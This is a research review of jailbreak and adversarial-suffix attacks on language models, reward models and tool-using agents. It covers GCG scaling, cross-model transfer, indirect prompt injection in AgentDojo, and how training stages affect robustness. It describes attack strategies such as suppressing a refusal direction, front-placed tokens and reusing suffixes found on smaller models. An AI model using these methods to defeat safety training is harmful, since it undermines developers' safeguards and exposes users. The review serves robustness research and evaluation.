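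The size a model needed to stay protected against adversarial tokens at the front of the text depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, stayed protected on Spam but not on Harmless, which is much harder. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once because such attacks take a lot of computation. With a suffix, software can process the original text once and reuse the result for every candidate, but a change at the front forces it to process the whole text again.

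Training on random suffixes lowered GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learn a simple rule for recognising strange suffixes, and that larger models already do something more sophisticated. GCG's success rate also started closer to 100% on small models, so they had more room to improve.

### Whether defence could win at larger scale

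To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much an attacker has to spend per text to succeed 2% of the time, and how this changes as the developer spends more on adversarial training. On a plot with logarithmic scales, a straight line corresponds to:

A = cDˢ

In the equation log A = s log D + c, A is the attack compute, D is the training compute, s is the slope and c is a constant. If s is 1, doubling the training compute doubles the compute the attacker needs. If s is 0.5, the developer has to use four times as much training compute to have the same effect. The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so doubling both sides' compute favours the attacker. The slope was even lower against new attacks or new positions for the attack tokens.

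In his 2024 talk on the earlier Pythia results, Gleave said that doubling the training compute doubled the compute needed for an attack. He added that the defence still needed orders of magnitude more compute than the attack. The slopes in the 2025 study are therefore worse for the developer than the proportional relationship he described.

Howe and colleagues nevertheless see a possible long-term advantage for defence. As models grew, the whole line moved up and to the left, meaning that the attacker needed more compute for a given amount of training. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

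This projection extends well beyond the data. The largest model in the comparison has fewer than 12 billion parameters, and the effect of size varied with the task even within that range. The measurements are also imprecise at a success rate of 2%. Howe and colleagues tested at most 500 attacked texts per model, and ten successes in 500 texts give a 95% Wilson interval of 1.1% to 3.6%.

A line can also move in the defender's favour without any gain in robustness if a study measures compute in FLOPs. Suppose a model ten times larger withstands the same number of attack iterations as a smaller one after the same number of training rounds. A fixed budget of training FLOPs then allows a tenth as many rounds for the larger model. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs about a third as many iterations, but each takes ten times as many FLOPs, so the whole attack takes about three times as many.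 Measuring compute as a share of pretraining compute avoids this effect for Pythia. By that measure, larger models in both families were still harder to attack after adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, which suggests that at least part of the shift reflects greater robustness.

The projection also holds only if attackers keep using the kind of attack that the developer trained against. It covers GCG suffixes, and Howe and colleagues found that moving the adversarial tokens to the front removes most of the protection. An attacker facing a suffix search that takes a lot of compute could put the tokens there instead, or find a suffix on a smaller model and reuse it on the larger one. Better search objectives would also reduce the compute attackers need. Developers could reduce theirs too, because methods that perturb a model's internal states find training examples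 with less compute than GCG does.

Finally, the comparison sets the full cost of training against the cost of attacking one text. At a 2% success rate, the attacker pays to attack about 50 texts for each success, while the developer's cost does not rise with the number of attacks. The comparison therefore overstates the developer's disadvantage when every text requires its own search, but a universal suffix would let the attacker spread the cost of a search over many texts. Gleave points out that larger models are more valuable to exploit, so attackers may be willing to pay more.

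The evidence is a reason to test larger models, but it does not yet support a forecast that defenders will win. That forecast depends most on the lines continuing to move and on attackers having no alternative that needs less compute than GCG suffixes. The tests with adversarial tokens at the front of the input already cast doubt on the second assumption.

### Three sizes of reward model

Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Skywork trained all three on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as Tamber and colleagues know, used no adversarial training. The attacks edited rejected responses or inserted a sentence into chosen ones. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks again count as 512 steps.

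| Attack | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
| HotFlip swaps | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
| Language-model swaps | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |
| Inserted sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The 3B model was the hardest to attack with each of the three kinds of edit. The 8B model was about as vulnerable as the 1B model and was the most likely to give a higher score to a response with an irrelevant sentence. The gap of nearly 20 points between the 3B and 8B models under HotFlip is too large to come from the choice of prompts alone.

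The robustness ranking again depends on whether effort is measured in steps or FLOPs. HotFlip attacks took an average of 166 steps on the 8B model and 230 on the 1B model, and by this measure the 8B model is the least robust of the 1B, 3B and 8B models. But if the compute per step is proportional to the number of parameters, an average attack on the 8B model takes almost six times as much compute as one on the 1B model and about 1.4 times as much as one on the 3B model, which makes the 8B model the most robust in FLOPs.

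These results are strong evidence that a larger, more accurate reward model isn't necessarily harder to fool. They don't show that 3 billion parameters is a particularly good size, because Tamber and colleagues tested only one model of each size, and the 8B model started from Llama 3.1 while the other two started from Llama 3.2. The 3B model may also leave wider gaps between the scores of chosen and rejected responses, which would make its preferences harder to flip even if the edits moved its scores as much as the other models' scores.

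How these models respond to edits may not predict how they respond to suffixes. In *Reward Under Attack*, optimised tokens raised the scores given by Skywork's 1.5B process reward model far more than those given by its 7B model, though the search may have missed suffixes that work on the larger model.

### Generators from different families

Tan and colleagues conclude from their GCG attacks that robustness rises with size, since the success rate on AdvBench fell from 62.6% on a 0.5B model to 4.0% on a 20B model. Their three models come from three different developers, so they differ in training as well as size. On harmful coding requests, the two smaller models were almost equally vulnerable.

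Differences between models of similar size can be just as large. Eddoubi and colleagues found GCG success rates ranging from 11% to 94% on five chat models with about 7 billion parameters. In jailbreak tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-235B was as easy to attack as Mistral 7B, despite having more than 30 times as many parameters.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of small models. It tests 59 chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, on 70 harmful questions. The 12 attacks include GCG, four other gradient-based methods, and hand-written and multi-turn jailbreaks. For 61% of the models, the average attack success rate was above 40%.

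Wang and colleagues found that a model's vulnerability was more closely related to its training than to its size. In most of their comparisons, models that had only supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, were 10% to 40% more robust than counterparts that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO can therefore make a model easier to attack, perhaps because the preference data favoured helpful answers over refusals.

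The survey covers many more models than the study by Tan and colleagues, but it measures a different kind of weakness. More than a third of the models answered over half of the harmful questions without any attack, so the high success rates of attacks on these models partly reflect an existing failure to refuse. The finding is also based on a narrower range of model sizes than Pythia and combines several kinds of attack. A trend within one family could disappear in a comparison across 15 families if their training differs enough.

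Cakar and colleagues report that smaller models remained vulnerable while larger ones resisted both suffix attacks and attacks based on the model's internal activations. The activation-based approach uses a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average hidden state on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. In one version of their suffix search, the objective is to minimise the average of:

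(h · d)²

Here h is the hidden state at one layer and position, d is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and the average runs over all layers and positions. A suffix that brings this number close to zero removes most of the model's refusal signal, without being optimized to produce any particular opening to the reply.

More than one kind of attack failed against the larger models, so a badly chosen opening is less likely to explain their resistance. But Cakar and colleagues limit the finding to the small amount of compute they used. They also describe it as consistent with larger and better safety-trained models being harder to jailbreak, which leaves open whether size or safety training is responsible.

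### Separating size from what changes with it

Howe and colleagues' adversarial training experiments suggest how safety training could make larger models more robust than smaller ones. If a developer trains every model in a family on the same safety examples, the larger ones may learn more from them. The difference in robustness would then depend on the training recipe, and a smaller model might catch up with more examples. In the experiments, adversarial training eventually brought the attack success rate on small classifiers below 5%, using more examples but less compute than large classifiers needed.

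A team could test whether larger generators are more robust only because they learn faster by running two experiments on chat models of different sizes from one family. In the first, every model would get the same safety examples. In the second, each model would get enough examples to reach the same refusal rate when not under attack. If larger models were more robust only in the first experiment, their advantage would come from learning faster. If they were also more robust in the second, size would seem to help in some other way too. The models should have the same pretraining data, since more data could affect robustness separately.

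Tan and colleagues offer search difficulty as the reason for their low success rate on the 20B model, but its effect needs to be checked separately. Ben-Tov and colleagues' results show how large that effect could be, although their models also come from different families. With standard GCG, the average suffix was about 17 times as universal on Qwen2.5-1.5B as on Llama 3.1 8B. With their improved objective and no extra computation, the ratio fell to about 4, so much of the apparent gap between the smaller and the larger model came from the search.

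Running each attack with increasing numbers of iterations would help distinguish a robust model from one that merely takes longer to attack. If the success rate against the larger model starts rising later but reaches the same level, the larger model only delays the attack. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, the success rate kept rising with attack compute at every model size, so their larger classifiers made attacks require more compute but did not make them infeasible.

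## Carrying results from one model family to another

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 and called its suffixes transferable because those found on one model also worked on others. Testers who can search for suffixes only on open models have to rely on transfer to test closed ones. Later experiments have found transfer much less dependable than the 2023 results suggested.

### The 2023 claim and its first correction

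To find suffixes that would transfer, Zou and colleagues summed the loss over 25 requests and several models. They ran the search twice on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and once on those two plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tested the three suffixes on five commercial models with 388 other requests.

| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
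|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna, better of two | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The high figures come from the last row, which counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes works on it, the fourth being the other three joined together. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for this row, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. Single suffixes succeeded much less often. On GPT-4 they beat the plain instruction by 16 to 21 percentage points, and the 21-point gain came from the better of two suffixes, chosen by its results on the test requests themselves. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also drew eight answers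 per request and counted the request as a success if any answer complied.

Transfer also depended on when the search stopped. In the run on four models, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models did not get worse. Zou and colleagues read this as possible overfitting to the source models. If they are right, the suffix with the lowest loss may not transfer best.

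Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested whether triggers transfer among 13 open models and found transfer "poor and inconsistent". They had released the work in 2024 as *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, where "universal" means across models, not across requests. Models trained by preference optimisation were extremely hard to jailbreak, while those trained only by fine-tuning were much less robust. A suffix that fails on a preference-optimised model may therefore fail because that model resists suffixes in general, not because the suffix is tied to its source model.

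### From a small Qwen model to larger agents

In a more recent test, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) applied GCG to agents, which are models that use tools such as email and banking software. The attack is an indirect prompt injection, planted in something the agent will read, such as a calendar entry. The tests ran in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, so the success count does not depend on a judge model.

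Each injection states the attacker's goal in plain words, with 15 optimised tokens before and 15 after. A single-task injection is optimised on one pair of tasks, the user's and the attacker's, while a universal one is optimised over 18 pairs. For the transfer test, Hofer and colleagues took injections optimised on Qwen3-4B and chose 20 task pairs on which the attack had worked at least some of the time. They ran the same injections on seven other models without further optimisation.

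| Model | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The source figures are high partly because of how Hofer and colleagues chose the task pairs. Over all 80 pairs, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B only 23% to 24% of the time. Injections chosen because they worked on one model will usually succeed somewhat less often on others, so the fall from 61.3% to 24.7% probably overstates the loss from moving to Qwen3-32B.

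On Qwen3-32B, universal injections retained about three quarters of their success rate on the source model, compared with two fifths for single-task injections. This may be because searching over many situations produces injections that depend less on peculiarities of one model's response to one prompt. Single-task injections did almost as well on the 235B model in the same family as on the 32B one.

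Some of the success on the larger Qwen models may not come from the optimised tokens. On Qwen3-4B, stating the attacker's goal in plain words, without optimised tokens, succeeded about 25% of the time in one of AgentDojo's four domains, about 20% in another, and almost never in the other two. Running the same goals with random tokens on each target would show how much of the 24.7% is due to transfer of the optimised tokens.

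The injections failed on models outside the Qwen family, with the partial exception of Gemini 2.5 Flash, where they worked 7.7% of the time on average. Hofer and colleagues suggest that Gemini may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than the other commercial models do. But they ran only four universal searches, and the average would be the same if one of the four injections worked on Gemini 31% of the time and the others never did.

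Hofer and colleagues conclude that GCG's strings are largely specific to a model family. Their results fit that conclusion, but every target outside the Qwen family was a commercial model with its own safety training, so the targets differed in more than family. GPT-5 also resisted attacks aimed at it directly. TAP, a method in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the injection, succeeded against GPT-5 in under 5% of attempts, although its universal version worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs. A small open model from another developer would have better isolated the effect of model family. Eddoubi and colleagues included such a model, DeepSeek, in their jailbreak tests, and suffixes from Qwen2.5 worked on some requests to it.

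### What predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for quantities inside models that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that do not. They used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. On each model, they ran GCG 100 times for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, a total of 990,000 attacked prompts per model. Their judge model agreed with human readers 98.65% of the time.

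Three of the quantities rely on v, the refusal direction that Cakar and colleagues also used, which points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. Let h be the hidden state at the end of a request and h′ the hidden state when the suffix is added:

Refusal connectivity = h · v

Suffix push = h · v − h′ · v

Orthogonal shift = length of the part of h′ − h that is perpendicular to v

Suppose v is (1, 0), h is (5, 1) and h′ is (1, 3). The request has a refusal connectivity of 5. The suffix push is 4, which leaves a refusal signal of 1. The orthogonal shift is 2. The fourth quantity is the similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and the request it is tried on.

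Similarity in meaning explained little of the variation in success, at most 5% on any model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues put the other three quantities into a joint logistic regression for each model. The table gives each regression's coefficients and the share of the variation its predictors explain.

| Suffixes from → tested on | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
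|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna → Vicuna | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2 → Llama 2 | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 → Llama 3.2 | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 → Qwen | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Qwen → Llama 3.2 | not significant | not significant | not significant | 4% |

A one-standard-deviation increase in one quantity, with the others at their averages, multiplies the odds of success by e raised to that quantity's coefficient. If an attack works 10% of the time, one more standard deviation of suffix push raises its success rate to about 24% on Llama 3.2 and about 80% on Llama 2. Suffix push has the largest effect of these quantities on every model except Vicuna. On Vicuna, how strongly the request itself activates refusal matters more.

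The opposite signs on connectivity and push make sense, because subtracting one from the other gives the refusal signal left after the attack. The model's refusal depends heavily on the hidden state at that point, so measuring the push comes close to measuring whether the model will refuse. The regression therefore shows how a successful suffix works, but not why a string optimised on one model should produce a large push on another.

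The evidence on that second point is limited. The first four rows of the table cover transfer between requests on a single model. Only the last two cover transfer between models, with 9,900 attacked prompts each instead of 990,000. The pattern for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen resembles the one within Qwen. So few attacks succeeded from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that none of the regression results were significant.

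Ball, Hasrati and colleagues describe this asymmetry as suffixes moving more easily from a better-aligned model to a less aligned one. A suffix that overcomes a strong refusal may well overcome a weak one. But Qwen was the model on which suffixes worked most widely, so suffixes from almost any source might transfer well to it. Testing both sets of suffixes on a third model would separate the effect of the source from that of the target.

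They also tried two ways of using the findings to change transfer. First, they reworded each request ten times and found that versions with a stronger refusal signal were slightly harder to attack. The correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which account for less than 1% and about 3% of the variation.

Second, they added a term to GCG's loss that favours a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift. On Llama 3.2, the push term raised average success from 1.38% to 2.14% at its best setting, across 40,000 attacked prompts. The orthogonal term raised it from 1.45% to 2.65% across 2,000 prompts. In each case they picked the best of six settings after seeing the results, and the strongest settings made the attack worse than ordinary GCG. The gains support the idea that these quantities help cause success. However, the gains are small in absolute terms, and because the suffixes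 were both generated and tested on Llama 3.2, they do not show that this method can improve transfer between models.

### Transfer between reward models

The first results on scoring models suggested that attacks transfer. In 2024, Raina and colleagues found short suffixes on FlanT5-xl that also worked on graders from three other developers, though those graders were prompted chat models, not reward models. A 2025 study found that attacks optimised on a 3B model transferred to a 70B scorer from the same family.

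Bukharin and colleagues ran the main test of transfer between reward models, checking whether Adv-RM responses written to fool one of their three large targets also fooled the others. They report some weak transfer of the attacks on Skywork's 27B model, and none between the two Nemotron models, which have 70 and 340 billion parameters.

Part of that negative result follows from the method. Adv-RM favours responses that score low on a second reward model. When the 340B Nemotron model was the target, the second model was the 70B Nemotron, so the attacks were almost certain to fail on it. The same applies to the attacks on Skywork when they were tried on the 70B model.

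The opposite direction is more informative. For attacks on the 70B model, Bukharin and colleagues used an unnamed in-house reward model as the second scorer, so the search did not discourage high scores from the 340B model, but the attacks still did not transfer. Despite their similar names, the two models are not one family in the sense of sharing an architecture and a tokenizer, since Nvidia built the 70B model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 340B model on its own Nemotron-4.

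In a smaller experiment, Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models from the same 8B base on the same preferences, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data. The policy still learned to raise one model's score while lowering the other's, so some errors are evidently specific to a single training run. The experiment doesn't show how common these errors are, because Adv-RM searches only for disagreements.

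In a fairer test for suffixes, a team would optimise a suffix on one reward model, add it to rejected responses, and count preference flips on a second model that was not used in the search. The team would also have to report how wide the second model's score gaps between chosen and rejected responses were before the suffix was added.

### What happens when a team tests with borrowed suffixes

Reporting a transfer result as the target's own robustness can be badly wrong. This happened in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024), which studied how different jailbreaks affect the hidden states of chat models. A reader commenting on the accompanying forum post, *jailbreak steering generalization*, pointed out that adversarial suffixes succeeded only about 3% of the time on Vicuna-13B in the study, while the original GCG paper reported more than 95%. The reader guessed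 that the new study used a stricter definition of success, and that the model was producing the target opening and then refusing.

The authors replied that their earlier figure had made Vicuna-13B look nearly immune because they had reused existing GCG suffixes without optimising them again for the model and the request, "relying too much on the 'transferable' claim". They ran new searches and corrected both the post and the paper. The published version, by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), gives a success rate of 85.5% on Vicuna-13B over 352 harmful requests.

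In the same paper, the pattern was reversed on MPT-7B, another open chat model. Newly optimised suffixes succeeded on only 12.8% of requests, and the researchers thought even that was an overestimate. In their main analysis of MPT-7B, they replaced these suffixes with the old borrowed one because it was among the attacks that worked well on this model. A new search can miss weaknesses that a borrowed suffix exposes, as also happened on DeepSeek in Eddoubi and colleagues' tests. A team that wants a tight lower bound on a model's weakness should try both and count a request as broken if either succeeds. It should also report which model each suffix came from.

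Reusing strings optimized on other models can also distort comparisons between attacks. Hofer and colleagues report success rates on GPT-5 of just under 5% for TAP and less than 1% for GCG. But TAP could query GPT-5 while it searched, whereas the GCG injections were optimized on smaller open models. Only the Qwen3-4B result compares the two search methods, because both attacked that model directly. TAP succeeded 45% of the time there, and GCG 24%.

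### Trends that recur and trends that do not

In Howe and colleagues' searches, attack success grew with attack compute in both Pythia and Qwen2.5, though model size helped less in Qwen2.5.

The regressions by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues offer a similar check on mechanisms, because each model was tested with suffixes optimised on that same model. A larger suffix push was associated with more success on all four models. So was a larger orthogonal shift when considered alone, but in the joint regression its coefficient was positive for Qwen and Llama 3.2 and negative for Vicuna and Llama 2. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so the two models with negative coefficients are closely related. With only four models, that could be a coincidence, but it suggests that counting each model separately exaggerates how often a finding has recurred.

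Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery compared very different kinds of jailbreak, from fictional scenarios to GCG suffixes. For each kind, they measured the average change it makes to a model's hidden state. On all four of their main models, these changes pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66, where 1 would mean the same direction. Subtracting the change typical of one kind of jailbreak also stopped many attacks of other kinds, far more than subtracting a random vector of the same length did. They obtained similar results on three more strongly aligned Llama models with a smaller set of jailbreaks.

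On three of the four main models, all except MPT-7B, the changes also pointed away from the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The kinds of jailbreak that suppressed this harmfulness signal most did not have the highest success rates. This need not contradict the strong effect of suffix push, which separates effective GCG suffixes from ineffective ones, because a fictional scenario may succeed in part by other means. Attacks weaken the signal in a fairly wide range of results, but a precise relationship between the amount of weakening and the success rate has so far appeared only among suffixes.

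Meade and colleagues found that models trained by preference optimisation were far more robust than models trained only by fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues' survey of small models mostly found the reverse. Both findings can be true if robustness depends on whether the preference data rewarded refusals. Two developers can use preference optimisation to teach quite different behaviour, so a finding about the procedure may not hold in another model family.

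### Why tokenizers and training data matter

Models that share a tokenizer are easier to attack together, because a GCG search can add the gradients of two models only if their vocabularies list the same tokens in the same order. Zou and colleagues could combine versions of Vicuna without changing the method because those versions share a tokenizer.

The tokenizer matters again when a finished suffix is moved to a new model, because the new model splits the text into tokens in its own way. One tokenizer might divide "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", and another into "unh" and "appy", so the second model would receive embeddings that were never tested in the search. This can happen even on a single model, because tokens picked separately during the search may merge differently when they are converted to text and tokenized again. Hofer and colleagues rejected every candidate that changed in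 this way. A suffix made of common whole words is probably less prone to the problem, which may have helped Raina and colleagues' suffixes transfer between graders.

Zou and colleagues found that their suffixes worked on models that represent the same text with completely different tokens, so transfer does not require a shared tokenizer. The Qwen3 models share a tokenizer, a training recipe and much of their training data, so the transfer that Hofer and colleagues saw within that family cannot be attributed to any one of these.

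Training data may also explain why some suffixes transfer better than others. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suggest this is why suffixes developed on Vicuna worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude. Research on image models makes this plausible. Ilyas and colleagues, cited by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, found that different image models tend to learn similar fragile features, so an input that exploits one of these features can fool several models.

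The 2023 results fit this explanation only loosely. Vicuna's suffixes succeeded almost as often on Google's PaLM 2 as on GPT-4, although PaLM 2 gave eight answers per request, which helped the attack. In another comparison in the same paper, suffixes from Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of black-box models, but that average does not show whether they worked best on Claude. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one base model, each on a different chatbot's outputs, and check whether each copy's suffixes work better on the chatbot that supplied its data.

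Shared ancestry helps a string to transfer between models, but it also makes a trend that recurs across them weaker evidence that the trend is general. If the direction of an effect were a coin toss in each lineage, four unrelated models would all match a prediction by chance one time in 16. Four models from only two lineages would do so one time in four, assuming relatives always agreed. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues' four models are closer to the second case, since three of them descend from Llama models. Testing one model with a different developer, tokenizer and training set gives better evidence that a trend is general than testing several more descendants of the same base.

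## Robustness from one training checkpoint to the next

Developers keep changing their models, so a robustness result may soon describe a version that few people still use. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Checkpoints can differ in several ways, and each difference needs its own test. One checkpoint of a model may have learned from more text in pretraining than another, gone through more stages of post-training (which turns a text predictor into an assistant), or been fine-tuned for a new purpose. Two training runs can also follow the same recipe and differ only in the random seed, which sets the order of the training data and other chance details.

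### More pretraining

Wang and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between the number of training tokens and attack success across their 59 small chat models. This correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It was −0.49 for harmful questions with no attack and −0.52 for PEZ, a gradient-based suffix attack, so models with more training tokens tended to be more robust. For two stronger attacks it was slightly positive, at 0.14 for Crescendo, which builds up to the request over several turns, and 0.15 for SimpleAdaptive, which combines a jailbreak template with an optimised suffix.

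On many of the models, PEZ did no better than asking the plain question. Its correlation may therefore show only that models with more pretraining refuse more plain requests.

The survey also compares finished models from 15 families rather than checkpoints from one training run, so the models with more pretraining may have had better safety training too. The amount of pretraining text does not determine robustness by itself. Llama-3.2-3B trained on 9 trillion tokens and had an average attack success rate of 39%, while two Phi-3 Mini models trained on 3.3 trillion and had rates of 33% and 37%. Wang and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which changing the share of safety-related text in pretraining changed the same model's robustness, so the content may matter more than the amount. A direct test would be to give several checkpoints from one pretraining run the same safety training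 and search for new suffixes against each.

### Tulu3 after each stage of post-training

The evidence on post-training is better because the developers of Tulu3-8B, an open model, released a version after each stage. They started from a pretrained Llama 3.1 model and applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked all four versions with the 200 HarmBench requests, allowing ten steps per attack. The table shows the attack success rates.

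| Version | GCG | PAIR | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The first row means little, since that version had not yet had any refusal training. Among the other three, the SFT version has the lowest attack success rate in every column. DPO raised the rates by 21, 33 and 17 points.

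Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that RLVR weakened the model further. That is clear for the template attack, which gained another 23 points, but GCG gained only 2 points, with overlapping confidence intervals, and PAIR gained only 4. Many of the templates give explicit instructions about how to reply, such as forbidding the usual words of refusal. The attacks may differ because RLVR made the model better at following such instructions, which would help an attacker who uses templates more than one who adds gibberish.

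The confidence intervals come from ten runs of each attack and extend between 1 and 3 points either side for the post-trained versions. They do not cover variation in training, because there is only one Tulu3 model for each stage.

### Whether the stage or its data is responsible

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO fits a model to a fixed set of preferences that contains few adversarial examples, and that RLVR's pass-or-fail rewards do little to keep a model's refusals well judged. They take both explanations from other papers and do not test them. Wang and colleagues suspect that preference data focused on helpfulness weakens refusals. They noticed that models with an added DPO stage often began with a refusal and then complied.

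Three pairs of models in their survey allow a partial check. In each row, the first figure is for the SFT-only version and the second is for the version with DPO added.

| Model | No attack | GCG | Average over the survey's 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 18.6%, 45.7% | 12.9%, 50.0% | 41.7%, 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 61.4%, 60.0% | 67.1%, 65.7% | 53.3%, 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 41.4%, 51.4% | 68.6%, 72.9% | 55.7%, 62.7% |

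The survey's headline increase of 10% to 40% matches the results for individual attacks if it is read as percentage points, but the averages for these pairs rose by 7 to 19 points. Under GCG, only MiniCPM changed clearly. The results for the two Danube models changed by one and three questions out of the 70 in the test set.

Most of MiniCPM's 37-point increase under GCG has nothing to do with suffixes. Before DPO, the attack succeeded less often than the plain question. After DPO, the model answered 45.7% of the plain questions, and the suffix added only about 4 points. DPO seems to have weakened this model's refusals in general. The same may have happened to Tulu3, but the main results of *Risk Under Pressure* include no success rate without an attack, so it is unclear whether it did.

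None of this proves that DPO is at fault, because a new stage also brings new training data. The best evidence that data matters comes from a different kind of model, Laya, which reads a text and a question and returns a probability for each of several named options. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and Akhil P, 2026) compares copies of Laya fine-tuned with the same method and the same number of examples. One copy had 761 extra examples that repeated earlier ones, while another had the same 761 with attacks added. New hand-written sentences meant to steer the model succeeded 33% of the time on the first copy and 3% on the second. Only the content of the examples differed, so the method cannot explain the gap.

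The second copy was less robust than the 3% suggests, since an attacker who could choose the best of 34 strings for each text still succeeded 58% of the time. Laya also does not generate text and cannot refuse, so the result does not establish what happened to Tulu3.

Wang and colleagues found, for example, that the generator DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, had an average attack success rate of 29%. Two models of the same size, with teachers from the same family but with reasoning about safety in their training data, had rates of 7% and 2%. The models may differ in other ways, but the gap is large and in the direction the data explanation predicts.

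Safety training can also help against one attack and fail against another. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, this training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% and the template attack's only from 86% to 83%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training used adversarial prompts in natural language, which PAIR produces but GCG does not.

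That would explain why the training did not help against GCG, but not why it made the model easier to attack. The ten-step limit may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues report a 70% success rate for GCG on their Qwen3-4B model, using different questions and a different judge, so the 36% may be due as much to the short search as to the model's robustness. Safety training could have made working suffixes quicker to find without making many more requests vulnerable. A longer search against both versions would test this.

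To separate the effect of a training stage from the effect of its data, a team could make four copies of one SFT checkpoint. They would train two with DPO, one on preference pairs about helpfulness only and one on pairs that also include refusals of harmful requests. The other two would continue with SFT on only the chosen responses from the same pairs. If both copies trained without safety data became easier to attack, the data would be the likely cause, but if only the DPO one did, the likely cause would be DPO itself. The team would also have to measure how often each copy complies with harmful requests when there is no attack.

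### Fine-tuned copies of one model

A company that adapts an open model for its own use may wonder whether suffixes found on the original still work on its copy. Many such copies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

W is a table of weights in the original model, and B and A are two much thinner tables that training adjusts. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness, or rank, of 8, B and A together hold about 65,500, or 0.4% as many.

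Even such a small correction can stop old suffixes from working. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) optimised suffixes on three open chat models, using an attack designed to produce transferable ones. On the original models, the attack succeeded on 89%, 38% and 81% of 100 harmful requests. When they tried each model's suffixes on its LoRA copy, the reported success rate was zero in all three cases.

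But Du and colleagues designed this adaptation as a defence. They picked 100 rare strings as traps and trained each copy so that a suffix search would move towards those strings without obtaining a harmful answer. An ordinary copy, such as one fine-tuned to answer customers' questions, has no such training, so its developer has no reason to expect the same protection.

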